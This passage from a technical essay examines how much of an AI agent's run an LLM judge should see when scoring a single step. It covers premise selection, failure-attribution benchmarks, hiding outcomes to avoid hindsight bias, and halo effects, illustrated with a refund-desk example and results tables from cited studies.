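Finding the premises was fairly easy. On grade-school problems, GPT-4o found 94% of the true premises, and 86% of those it listed were right. Missing a premise does more harm than adding an unnecessary one, because it leaves the judge without something it needs. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking the models about every pair of steps separately, but this took many more calls and led them to list too many premises.

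They compared this method with a judge that saw the problem and the whole solution so far and had to choose between "correct", the two kinds of mistake and "accumulation error" in a single answer. The table gives the accuracy on grade-school solutions that ended in a wrong answer, counting the two kinds of mistake as one.

| True status of the step | Llama 3.1 70B, whole prefix | Llama 3.1 70B, premises | GPT-4o, whole prefix | GPT-4o, premises |
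|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 88.8% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| Contains a mistake | 60.9% | 75.3% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Accumulation error | 12.0% | 57.5% | 13.2% | 44.9% |

GPT-4o's average accuracy rose by 4 to 11 points across four sets of problems. But this gain can't all be attributed to the narrower view, because the methods differed in other ways. The comparison judge had to recognise accumulation errors directly, while the premise method worked them out from its own earlier verdicts. The premise method also asked two separate questions, while the comparison judge was given one question with four possible answers. A test that changed only the text shown to the judge, keeping the questions and algorithm the same, would isolate the effect of the narrower view.

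The premise method also raised more false alarms. On fully correct solutions to competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9% and GPT-4o's from 98.6% to 91.8%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, got worse overall on the competition problems. All of these models date from 2024, and another model, o1-preview, supplied the reference labels, of which people checked only a sample. The exact gains are therefore weak evidence of how much the method would help today's judges.

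The idea of an accumulation error will stay useful longer than the numbers. In the refund run, step 5 truthfully reports a payment that the agent should not yet have made. Fan and colleagues' labels would mark both the payment and the report as incorrect. A separate label for step 5 would show the developer that the report is a consequence of the earlier fault rather than a second fault.

Premises have a serious limitation for agents, though, because the method can only pick them from steps in the run, and the agent skipped the eligibility check. A model asked what the refund relied on would probably name the order and the policy, and the judge would then find that $108 follows from both. The judge has to learn that the check was required from a source outside the run, such as the desk's written procedure.

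*AgentRx* (2026) presents one way of adding it. At each step, the system selects the constraints that apply, checks them against the run so far, and logs each violation with its evidence. A judge then reads the log alongside the trajectory and can overrule an entry if the context justifies it. For the refund desk, the constraint would apply whenever the agent issues a refund and would require an earlier result showing that the order qualifies.

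### Checking one step or searching the whole chain

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, tested judges on a single step with its prefix and on a complete chain of reasoning. They took 450 correct solutions, with a median length of 13 steps, from the human-labelled set that Lightman and colleagues collected. They had a model replace one step near the middle of each solution with a plausible rewrite that did not follow from what came before.

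In one task, the judge saw the replacement step and everything before it, and had to decide whether the step followed. In the other, it saw the whole altered solution and had to name the faulty step. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the original solutions to count false alarms.

| Judge | One step: fault caught | One step: false alarms | Whole chain: exact step named | Whole chain: false alarms |
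|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

This result doesn't clearly show that judging one step at a time is better, because the two judges do different tasks. The single-step judge is told where to look, while the other has to search about 13 places.

The false-alarm rates are even harder to compare, because one is per step and the other is per solution. Suppose o4-mini checked all 13 steps of a sound solution separately, with a 10.4% chance of a false alarm each time. If its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one step in about 76% of sound solutions (1 − 0.896¹³). When it searched the whole chain at once, it wrongly flagged 40.4% of them. A judge's mistakes probably aren't independent, so 76% may be too high. Still, a designer who replaces one search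 with many separate checks could easily end up with more false alarms per run.

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini caught more of the faults that came later in a solution, where the prefix was longer, so the results also give little support to the idea that a long prefix distracts the judge. Later faults may be easier to catch because they have more earlier material to contradict. The solutions had 30 steps or fewer, so the finding doesn't carry over to agent runs with hundreds of pages of tool output.

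In another experiment, relevant to the missing eligibility check, Mittal and Arike deleted steps from the middle of correct solutions and asked the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, the judges still gave average scores between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1, which was given the original solution and told which steps were missing, produced the reference score of 2.17.

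A judge that sees the whole record can still overlook a gap. In the refund example, "Is anything missing?" would be a weak question even if the judge had every earlier step, because it doesn't specify what to look for. A better question is "Does any result before the refund state that this order qualifies?"

### Finding the step that sank a run

Research on failed agent runs, known as failure attribution, has compared similar arrangements. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, a collection of 184 failures from multi-agent systems. Experts marked the decisive error in each run, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

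Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of finding the error. In the all-at-once method, the judge read the complete log and named a step. In the step-by-step method, it read and assessed one step at a time, stopping at the first one it considered wrong. In binary search, the judge chose which half of the log contained the error, then repeated this with the chosen half.

A year later, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on TraceElephant, a new set of 220 failed runs with much fuller records. The table shows how often each method identified the right step when the judge was also given the task's correct answer.

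| Method | Who&When, automatically built systems | Who&When, hand-built system | TraceElephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 12.5% | 5.3% | 28.1% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 6.9% | 12.9% |

Reading step by step was best on Who&When, where the all-at-once method did worse than random guessing on the automatically built systems (19.1%). But on TraceElephant, the all-at-once method was clearly ahead.

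Chen and colleagues suggest that their longer runs overloaded the judge in the later calls of the step-by-step method. That explanation is incomplete, because Magentic-One, the hand-built system they tested, averaged almost the same number of model calls on both benchmarks (29.3 and 28.8). Fuller records make each step longer, though, so the judge may still have had more text to read.

Part of the original lead was also unreliable. The percentages for the hand-built system imply fewer than 60 logs, so the gap between 5.3% and 7.0% is a single log. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reruns these methods on smaller test portions of Who&When and finds that results typically vary by 2 to 5 points between runs. It warns against drawing conclusions from smaller differences.

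More importantly, finding the decisive error is a different task from scoring a step. To tell whether a mistake decided the outcome, the judge has to know whether the system could still have recovered. In TraceElephant, if one agent invents a fact and a later agent assigned to verify it fails to catch it, the verifier's step counts as the decisive error. A judge that reads forward and stops at the first mistake would find a real error but name the wrong step. These experiments therefore can't settle which view is best for judging whether a given step was sound.

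A judge can form a roughly correct impression of a run without being able to locate the fault. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, GPT-4o read whole logs from the hand-built system and named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%. Allowing a margin of error also changed how the methods ranked in Zhang and colleagues' study. When guesses within five steps of the true error counted as correct, the all-at-once method succeeded in 43.1% of hand-built cases and the step-by-step method in 33.6%.

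The all-at-once method also used far fewer tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), about 17,000 per run compared with 88,000 for reading step by step. A sensible use is to find a suspicious stretch of a run, which a step judge can then examine closely. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar approach, in which the judge named the responsible agent from the whole log and then checked only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy on the hand-built system from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used 149,000 tokens per run.

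All three methods got worse as logs grew, and on runs of 93 to 130 steps they found almost none of the errors. Newer models should do better, but being able to take in more text at once (a larger context window) may not be enough. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) notes that the logs in most existing benchmarks already fit comfortably into current context windows, and argues that larger windows do not necessarily make long logs easier to analyse, because the judge still has to find the relevant evidence.

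### Giving the judge what the agent had

The contents of the record may matter more than how much of it the judge reads. Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote, but often not the instructions and messages it had received. Chen and colleagues recorded both, then removed parts of the record. The all-at-once method named the right step in 28% of cases with the full record, 18% without the agents' inputs, and 16% when the description of the system and its tools was also removed.

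This is strong evidence against giving the judge only the agent's own output. If an agent acts on a wrong number, the judge needs the agent's inputs to determine whether the agent misread the number or received it that way. In the refund run, a judge given "refund $108" without the policy text could not distinguish a correct deduction from an invented one.

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that sees, for each step, what the agent had at that moment, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the available tools, and what the agent did next. The judge doesn't see later steps or its own verdicts on earlier ones. Hiding later steps is fair to the agent, because the judge can't blame it for ignoring something it could not have known.

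With this view, the judge may fault the agent for omitting work it was about to do, so the prompt includes an instruction to assume that the agent will do what it has announced, unless the run is ending. The judge also sees a tool call before its result comes back. This works for judging whether a refund was justified, but not for the rubric's question about whether the payment went through.

Pisupati and colleagues ran three such judges on customer-service and data-science tasks, and had professional annotators review every step that the judges flagged. Pooling the published counts gives these results:

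| Judge | Steps flagged | Right step and right reason | Right step, poor reason | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

The better judges therefore flagged the right step in 84% and 87% of cases, slightly below the 88% reported in the paper's abstract for the strongest one. This is encouraging for a judge that sees only the prefix. But the annotators did not look for errors that the judges had missed, so the study provides little evidence about how many there were. It also did not compare judges that saw less or more of the trajectory. The same model did far better with more reasoning, and the judges were prompted to flag even inefficient steps, so how much they saw is only one of several possible explanations for the results.

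### A judge that looks things up

A designer can give the judge tools and let it search for evidence instead of choosing the evidence in advance. Zhuge and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as Agent-as-a-Judge. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 516 trajectories from web search, file and database work, and office software. The judge could run searches, query the database or inspect the document the agent had edited.

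The tools raised GPT-5-mini's overall F1 score at its low reasoning setting from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The largest gains came in presentations, where the written record of clicks shows little of what is on the slide. Gains on one of the database sets were only 2 to 6 points. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.0 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with them, so tools did not always make up for a weaker model. More reasoning didn't reliably help, since GPT-5-mini did better at the medium setting than at the high one.

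However, AJ-Bench does not test step scoring. Its labels apply to whole trajectories or to single items in a search answer. For the database and office tasks, the judge inspects the environment as it was at the end of the run, but scoring step 4 requires the environment as it was at step 4.

In the refund example, live access could even lead to the wrong verdict. The judge might run the eligibility check itself, find that the order qualifies, and pass the step. But the criterion is whether the desk had confirmed eligibility before it paid, and a check the judge runs afterwards doesn't show that. A step judge should therefore use its tools to search the record up to the step, and consult outside sources only for criteria about whether a fact was true.

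Chen and colleagues tested a judge that searched only the saved record, opening entries as needed. It identified the right step in 30.3% of cases, compared with 28.1% for a judge that read the whole record at once. The difference is about five runs, which is too small to justify the added complexity by itself. Letting the judge rerun the system from a suspicious point raised the figure to 33.3%, but steps with real effects, such as issuing a refund, should not be repeated for scoring.

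Searching makes more sense when the record is too long to read in one go. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that first maps how the steps influenced one another. The judge uses this map to find and open the original log entries, so it doesn't have to rely on a summary. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) instead has a reviewer go through the run in segments and update a running note after each one. A note is simpler, but if the reviewer leaves something out of it, later judgements can go wrong without anyone noticing.

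### Assembling the view for one step

The evidence supports removing irrelevant text, but not removing the prefix as a matter of course. If the prefix is short, the easiest solution is to show all of it. The refund has only three steps before it, so there is little to gain from selecting among them. For longer runs, a designer can assemble a smaller view as follows:

1. **State the task.** Include the customer's request and the part of the written procedure that governs this kind of step.
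2. **State the sub-goal and the criterion.** Give the judge the sub-goal that the step serves and the one question it has to answer.
3. **Collect the established facts.** Go through the evidence column of the rubric and copy the matching tool results from the prefix word for word, each with its step number. The agent's own statement that it has checked something is not an established fact.
4. **List every earlier call.** One line for each is enough. The list lets the judge confirm that a check is missing, and it has to be complete to serve this purpose.
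5. **Add the step.** Show the exact call with its arguments.
6. **Add the result of the step, if the criterion needs it.** The tool's response settles whether the payment went through. It doesn't help to decide whether the agent had grounds to pay.

For the eligibility criterion, the view of step 4 would look like this:

| Part | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The customer wants to return the item; the desk must run an eligibility check before any refund | Customer's message; written procedure |
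| Sub-goal | The desk has confirmed that the order qualifies for a refund | Rubric |
| Criterion | The desk had confirmed eligibility before money moved | Rubric |
| Established facts | Identity confirmed | Result of step 1 |
| | One item, $120 | Result of step 2 |
| | 10% restocking fee | Result of step 3 |
| Earlier calls, complete | Verify customer; look up order; read return policy | Log of steps 1 to 3 |
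| Step | Refund $108 | Call at step 4 |
| Result | Left out for this criterion; "Refund completed" for the payment criterion | Response at step 4 |

The judge can now see that none of the three earlier calls checked eligibility and that none of their results mentions it. The view doesn't include a line such as "eligibility: not checked", because that would give the judge the verdict. It also leaves out the reply in step 5 and any scores for earlier steps.

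A list of calls would not show a supervisor's approval that arrived as an ordinary message. If the rubric accepts such approvals, the designer also has to give the judge the messages that came before the refund, or let it search them. The judge needs the same access if the rubric allows exemptions, since the customer may have mentioned in passing that the item was faulty.

The person or program that assembles the view can also make mistakes, and the judge cannot detect them. If a program fails to copy the identity result, the judge will fail a correct refund on the identity criterion. As with premises, it is safer to include a few extra facts. It is also safer to have the judge answer "cannot tell" when the list of calls shows a relevant check whose result is missing from the view. The designer can then fetch that result and ask again.

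## Hiding the outcome and later steps from the judge

Hiding the reply in step 5 from the judge when it scores step 4 is fair to the agent. It also guards against the judge grading the ending instead of the step, which may happen when the judge knows how the run ended. Psychologists found this fault in people long before language models were used as judges.

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias in people

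In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions and monetary gambles that other people had made under uncertainty, and how each had turned out. The students then rated the quality of the thinking, the competence of the decision maker, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, so the outcome should not have affected their ratings. But they gave better ratings to decisions that had turned out well.

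The first of these studies had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the study with 692 and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

Hindsight bias affects how predictable a result seems, unlike outcome bias, which affects how good a decision seems. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on hindsight bias. People who had read that an event happened rated it as more likely than people who had not, even when the report was false. The essay *Hindsight bias* gives an example of the method, in which five groups of students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four of the groups were each told that a different outcome had occurred, and the fifth was not told any outcome.

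Most of Fischhoff's participants did not notice the effect. They overestimated what they would have known without the information, and what other people had known. However, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the original experiments and two failed ones. Researchers have since found hindsight bias in many other settings, so the failures are more a reason to doubt the original experiments than the effect itself.

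Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. If the same is true of language models, adding "ignore the outcome" to a judge's prompt would be a poor substitute for removing the outcome.

### How the ending can mislead a judge

The $108 refund fails the eligibility criterion even if the order later turns out to qualify. But if the shop audits the refund a week later and finds that the order did qualify, a judge that has read the audit may pass the refund anyway, because the customer was owed the money.

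A bad ending can mislead the judge in the opposite direction. In another version of the example, the agent does run the eligibility check and the tool approves the order, but the tool's data are a day old and the customer has already received the money in a shop. Paying is reasonable on the evidence available. A judge that knows about the double payment may call the refund careless, or decide that the agent should have suspected old data.

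The outcome gives the judge some evidence about the steps, since good steps lead to good results more often than bad ones do. But the developer usually knows the outcome already, so a step score that repeats it adds nothing. Such a score also hides the runs in which the quality of the steps doesn't match the outcome.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) found that language models can show hindsight bias too. It tested 20 models on invented management decisions and scored the bias from −1 to 1, where 0 means none. The average was 0.33, and individual models ranged from 0.12 to 0.53. The models date from 2024 or earlier and were making decisions, not judging an agent's steps, so the result makes hindsight bias in a step judge plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

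### What happened when a judge knew the verdict

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, measured how much knowing the outcome changes a judge's scores. For each of 158 software bugs from seven Python projects, they asked agents to write a test that would catch the bug. The agents could read the code and run draft tests on the buggy version, but never saw the fix. Three small open models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, produced 1,255 runs.

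Each run had two results:

- **The visible verdict.** The researchers ran the submitted test once on the buggy code. A useful test has to fail there, and 722 did. The other 533 runs produced a test that passed, a test that didn't work, or no test at all.
- **The sealed result.** They then ran the test on the repaired code, did so again to check that the result was stable, and ran it on code with an unrelated change. A successful test had to pass once the bug was gone and keep failing after the unrelated change. Only 208 tests succeeded. Neither the agents nor the judge ever learned this result.

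The main judge was Qwen3-32B, an open model. It read each run and rated the quality of the work from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, such as whether the test was specific to the bug. The researchers never asked it to predict anything. They averaged the five ratings and calculated how well the average separated the 208 successes from the other runs. They then repeated the whole process under three more conditions that differed only in what the judge saw.

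| What the judge saw | AUC | Change from the run alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The run alone | 0.728 | – |
| The run and the correct bug fix | 0.744 | +0.016 (−0.012 to +0.043) |
| The run and the visible verdict | 0.831 | +0.103 (+0.061 to +0.149) |
| The run without any tool outputs | 0.718 | −0.010 (−0.070 to +0.050) |

Only showing the judge the verdict made a clear difference. It also raised AUC by 0.071 for a 14-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring. Removing the tool outputs appeared to hurt the ordinary 14-billion-parameter judge, whose AUC fell by 0.047, so smaller judges may depend more on the raw evidence.

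The visible verdict is a strong clue to the sealed result, because a test that didn't fail on the buggy code could not succeed. A higher AUC therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the judge assessed the work better. Based on the published counts, a score that only repeated the verdict would have an AUC of about 0.75, which is higher than the judge achieved by reading the run. The judge's "quality" rating partly reflected the verdict, which the developer already knew.

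Yan and colleagues call this gain a re-encoding of the verdict. They tested this by predicting the sealed result with a statistical model that already included the visible verdict and the cost of the run. Adding the blind judge's score raised the AUC by 0.050, and adding the informed judge's score raised it by 0.056. The informed judge's lead thus shrank from 0.103 to 0.006, as one would expect if most of it came from the verdict.

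They also argue that the 0.056 is suspicious, since the model already had the verdict and real information can't count twice. This is less convincing, because the blind score adds nearly as much even though it has no verdict to repeat. In an appendix they accept that the informed score adds nothing clear beyond the blind score, and base their claim on the 0.103.

The type of leak seems to matter. If an agent had run its draft test, the log showed whether the test failed on the buggy code, so the judge could often have worked out the verdict from the log. But removing all the logs made no clear difference, while stating the verdict outright made a large difference. The statement that a run passed or failed is therefore the first thing to remove.

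### What a blind score adds

Hiding the outcome is worthwhile only if the developer learns something new from the blind score. Yan and colleagues tested this by having five judges score the same runs without seeing the verdict. The last column shows how much each score improved a prediction that already used the verdict, the number of tokens and turns, and the time taken.

| Judge | AUC alone | Added to verdict and cost (95% interval) |
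|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.642 | +0.014 (−0.011 to +0.050) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.676 | +0.020 (−0.014 to +0.060) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.665 | +0.023 (−0.006 to +0.065) |
| Qwen3-14B with reasoning | 0.700 | +0.018 (−0.012 to +0.057) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.728 | +0.050 (+0.013 to +0.095) |

Only the largest judge clearly added anything. In direct comparisons on the same runs, it added 0.027 to 0.036 more than the smaller judges. Gemma-3-27B, from another model family, added 0.049. But Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses only about three billion at a time, added just 0.010, so a model's total size doesn't reliably predict how much it will add.

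The benefit also depended on the agent. The 32-billion-parameter judge added 0.110 on runs by the smallest agent, but only 0.020 and 0.012 on runs by the other two. The visible verdict and the cost predicted success much less well for the smallest agent, so the judge could add more. A blind score is also useful among runs that look equally successful. Among the 722 tests that correctly failed on the buggy code, 42.0% of those with above-median scores met the sealed standard, compared with 17.2% of the rest. A developer could use the score to decide which apparent successes to inspect.

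The researchers then added eight simple counters to the prediction, such as how many files the agent had read, how many searches it had made and whether it had ever run its own test. The judge's contribution fell from 0.050 to 0.020, and they concluded that the counters capture most of the predictive information in the judge's scores.

The published totals don't really support this conclusion. Without the judge's score, adding the counters raised the prediction's AUC only from 0.826 to 0.827. The judge's contribution shrank because the prediction using all the variables did worse (0.847) than the one using only the verdict, the cost and the judge's score (0.876). The extra variables may have picked up quirks of particular projects. Counters are easy to log, but these results don't show that they can replace the judge.

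The judge also gave each run a total from 0 to 100 in the same call as the five ratings. This total had an AUC of 0.705, lower than the 0.728 for a plain average of the ratings. The study did not test why. Averaging cancels some of the errors in the individual ratings, while an overall score may give too much weight to a single point. The gap is small, and the researchers chose the average after looking at a pilot, so the result is modest evidence for preferring averages.

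These figures may not apply directly to step judges. The judges in this experiment scored whole runs, and even without the verdict they saw every step up to the end. All the runs came from one kind of programming task, and two of the seven projects supplied 91% of the successes. The judges were open models with at most 32 billion parameters. A frontier model might be better at ignoring the outcome, or better at using it, and this experiment doesn't show which.

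### Judging each step before the next one

Removing the verdict still leaves the later steps, which may give it away. *Causal stepwise evaluation*, a method from Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, removes those as well. The judge's verdict on step k is

Eval_aspect(Stepₖ | Q, C₍<ₖ₎), where C₍<ₖ₎ = {Step₁, …, Stepₖ₋₁}

Here Q is the question and C₍<ₖ₎ is the prefix, so the judge receives the same input as a process reward model. It separately evaluates relevance (whether the step addresses a necessary part of the problem) and coherence (whether the step follows from the ones before it). The researchers also tested correctness as a third aspect.

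The researchers compared the method with a judge that saw the complete solution, using 100 solutions to grade-school problems and 100 to competition problems, half of them with errors. Six experts in mathematics education, three for each set, labelled every step for relevance and coherence. The table shows agreement with the human labels, measured by macro-F1, for a small judge and for the strongest one.

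| Judge and aspect | Grade school, whole solution | Grade school, prefix only | Competition, whole solution | Competition, prefix only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness | 59.4 | 68.7 | 67.6 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, relevance | 59.9 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, coherence | 62.7 | 66.6 | 61.9 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o, correctness | 74.5 | 78.8 | 79.8 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o, relevance | 73.3 | 73.7 | 70.4 | 71.1 |
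| GPT-4o, coherence | 75.9 | 77.2 | 69.5 | 69.6 |

Hiding the later steps mostly helped, but GPT-4o, the stronger judge, gained only about one point or less on relevance and coherence. Some judges got worse. On the competition problems, Qwen2.5-32B's score for coherence fell from 70.0 to 68.1, and Qwen3-32B's score for correctness fell from 82.3 to 80.6.

The larger gains in correctness may be partly an artefact. On the competition problems, GPT-4o was 82.1% accurate with the whole solution and 92.2% accurate with the prefix. If the scores were calculated over one pool of steps, the first accuracy is compatible with its macro-F1 only if at least 24% of the steps were faulty, and the second only if at most 16% were. Unless the researchers averaged the scores in some unusual way, they seem to have marked the two methods against different labels. GPT-4o's grade-school figures don't have this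 problem, so its gain there, from 74.5 to 78.8, is easier to believe.

Do and colleagues attribute the improvement to the absence of hindsight bias, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. Judging from the prefix also means assessing each step separately, which could itself improve the results. A better test would keep the separate assessments and change only whether the judge sees the later steps. It could also measure whether the judge is more lenient towards faulty steps in solutions that reach the right answer.

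Still, hiding the outcome and later steps rarely did much harm in these tests, so it is a reasonable default for judging whether a step was sound.

### Right answers with broken reasoning

A right answer is weak evidence that the steps were valid. Do and colleagues studied solutions to grade-school problems that contained at least one invalid step. Of those in which every step was relevant and coherent, 52% still reached the right answer, compared with 24% of the others. A judge that relied on the answer would approve many of these flawed solutions.

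In this failure, which researchers call fallacy oversight, the judge ignores faults in the reasoning because the final result is correct. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) measures it in current models with a test from CALM, an earlier benchmark of judge biases. The test uses 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one better explained than the other. An older model rewrites the better-explained answer so that its reasoning is nonsense but its conclusion stays the same. The judge compares the two answers before and after the rewriting, and should switch its preference to the unaltered answer.

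The middle column shows how often the judge failed to switch, adjusted for verdicts that change by chance. The last column, calculated from the judge's published accuracy, shows how often it had already preferred the other answer before the rewriting.

| Judge | Flaws overlooked, per 100 | Already preferred the other answer, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 6 |
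| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 2 |

The last column matters because the formula counts every unchanged verdict as an overlooked flaw. A judge that preferred the other answer from the start, and still prefers it after the rewriting, has made no error. Such cases could explain nearly all of GPT-6.1 Sol's 7 and less than half of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 10, so the real rates for the 2026 models are probably lower than the published ones.

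Showing current judges the answer may still be unsafe, because the broken reasoning in this test is hard to miss. In one example, the solution works out the price of a magazine by dividing by the number of unicorn horns in a fairy's tale. The judge also sees a sound solution next to the broken one, which makes the difference obvious. A step judge normally has nothing to compare a step with, and the faults it has to find are more like a missing eligibility check. The results show that current models don't simply reward right answers whatever the reasoning, but they give little idea of how often a model would miss a subtler fault.

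### Where the outcome leaks

Deleting the final answer is not enough, because an agent's record can reveal the ending in many other places.

| Leak | Example | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing summary | "Your refund of $108 is on its way" | End the view at the step under judgement |
| Later correction | "I should have checked eligibility first" | End the view at the step, and judge the correction as a step of its own |
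| Test logs | "All 14 tests passed" | Keep only logs that the agent had already received; delete the grader's output and any status field |
| Run length | "Step 4 of 5" | Number the steps without giving a total; leave out total time and cost |
| Summary of earlier steps | "The agent then wrongly issued a refund" | Write the summary from the prefix alone |
| Judge's instructions | "Find the mistake in this failed run" | Use the same wording for all runs |
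| Judge's tools | A search that opens later messages | Limit the search to entries before the step |
| File names | "failed_run_017" | Use neutral identifiers |

Cutting the record at the step being scored removes the first two leaks. Logs need more care because the agent may have acted on them. If a programming agent ran a test in step 6 and changed its code in step 7, the judge needs the test's output to assess the change. The judge doesn't need the results of the grader's final test run, since the agent never saw them.

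The length of a run can reveal a lot about its outcome. Yan and colleagues used a model to predict the results in each project from those in the other projects. Its AUC was 0.668 with the visible verdict alone and 0.826 when they added measures of the resources each run used. How long an agent worked was evidently a strong clue to whether it succeeded. A judge that reads "step 4 of 60" may guess that something went wrong, so it should see only the number of the current step.

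The judge's instructions can reveal the outcome, which is easy to overlook because they aren't part of the record. Developers often study failed runs first and tell the judge that the run failed. This is unavoidable when the task is to find the error that caused the failure, but the resulting labels shouldn't also be used as neutral step scores. Scores from earlier judge calls can also reveal the outcome if the judge that produced them had seen it.

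Criteria that depend on a later result, such as whether the payment went through, can go in a separate call so that the prompt for judging eligibility doesn't include that result.

A simple check catches most mistakes in this process. It replaces everything after step 4 of a run with a different ending and builds the view of step 4 again. The two views should match character for character. If they differ, something from the ending has reached the judge.

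### Steps that only their consequences can justify

One might object that some steps are valuable only for what they lead to. A question to a customer is good if it brings out the missing fact, and an experiment is good if it rules something out. A judge that sees only the prefix can't assess whether either worked.

Persuasion is an extreme case. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on games such as Avalon, in which players with secret roles argue and vote. It would be hard to score a speech in such a game without knowing whether it changed anyone's vote. But when agents were rewarded only for winning, training was unstable and the gains were unreliable. They learned to steer votes when the reward directly measured their influence on votes. This suggests that if a step has to be judged by its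 consequences, its most immediate effect is a better measure than the final outcome.

Outcomes can also be evidence of a decision's quality. Baron and Hershey's students had all the information the decision maker had, but an evaluator with less information can reasonably take a good result as a sign that the decision maker knew something the evaluator didn't. *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992) examines when judging by results is justified. A weak judge that can't follow a difficult step may be in a similar position, since a right answer makes it more likely that the step was correct.

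For such a judge, it's better to supply the missing information than the outcome. The designer can add the relevant rule, the correct value for that step or, with more caution, a reference solution. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, adding the correct bug fix had no clear effect on the scores, though the experiment covered only one judge and one kind of task. In the refund example, a reference that stated whether the order qualified would give the judge the fact that the agent failed to check.

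Most of the objection disappears if the designer asks two questions instead of one. The first is whether the step was sound on what the agent knew, and the judge answers it from the prefix. The second is whether the step helped, and the judge answers it in another call with the later results in view. These constructed versions of the refund show how the answers can differ:

| What happened | Sound on what the agent knew? | Did it help? |
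|---|---|---|
| No eligibility check; the order qualified | No | Yes |
| No eligibility check; the order did not qualify | No | No |
| The check approved the order, and it qualified | Yes | Yes |
| The check approved the order from outdated data; it did not qualify | Yes | No |

The first row is the $108 refund. A single "quality" score would have to reflect only one of the two answers or average them into a number that describes neither. Keeping the answers separate shows what needs fixing, which is the agent in the first two rows and the shop's eligibility tool in the last.

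The second question, whether the step helped, is hard to answer from one run because luck affects the outcome. A reasonable search may find nothing for one customer but save the next customer's order. If a task can safely run many times, a developer can restart it from just before and just after the step and compare the success rates, which averages out much of the luck. A real refund can't be repeated this way, so the answer will often rest on a single outcome. It should then carry less weight than the answer to whether the step was sound.

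## Halo effects when criteria or steps are judged together

Using separate calls to ask whether a step was sound and whether it helped also guards against the halo effect, which psychologists first measured in people. In a joint call, a judge that has just credited the agent with calculating $108 correctly may be more likely to accept that the agent had also confirmed eligibility.

### People who rate several things at once

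Thorndike (1920), in *A constant error in psychological ratings*, studied military officers' ratings of other men on qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character. He found the correlations between these ratings "too high and too even". The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. Intelligence correlated 0.58 with leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character. For three other raters, physique correlated on average 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character.

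The correlation of 0.51 between ratings of physique and intelligence seems too high, because a cadet's build reveals little about his intelligence. Intelligence should also be more closely related to leadership than to physique, yet the intelligence ratings correlated about equally with both. Thorndike concluded that the raters thought of each man as generally good or generally poor, and that this impression influenced every rating they gave him.

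The psychologist Daniel Kahneman noticed the same problem in his own marking. Crooked Timber's *Evaluating students* (2012) quotes his account of reading each student's exam essays in a row and finding that the student's marks were strikingly alike. He suspected that the first essay had an outsized effect on the total. He then switched to marking one question for all students before moving on to the next. According to LitCharts' guide to *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, where he tells the story, each student's marks then varied more from essay to essay, and he found it harder to give a coherent grade.

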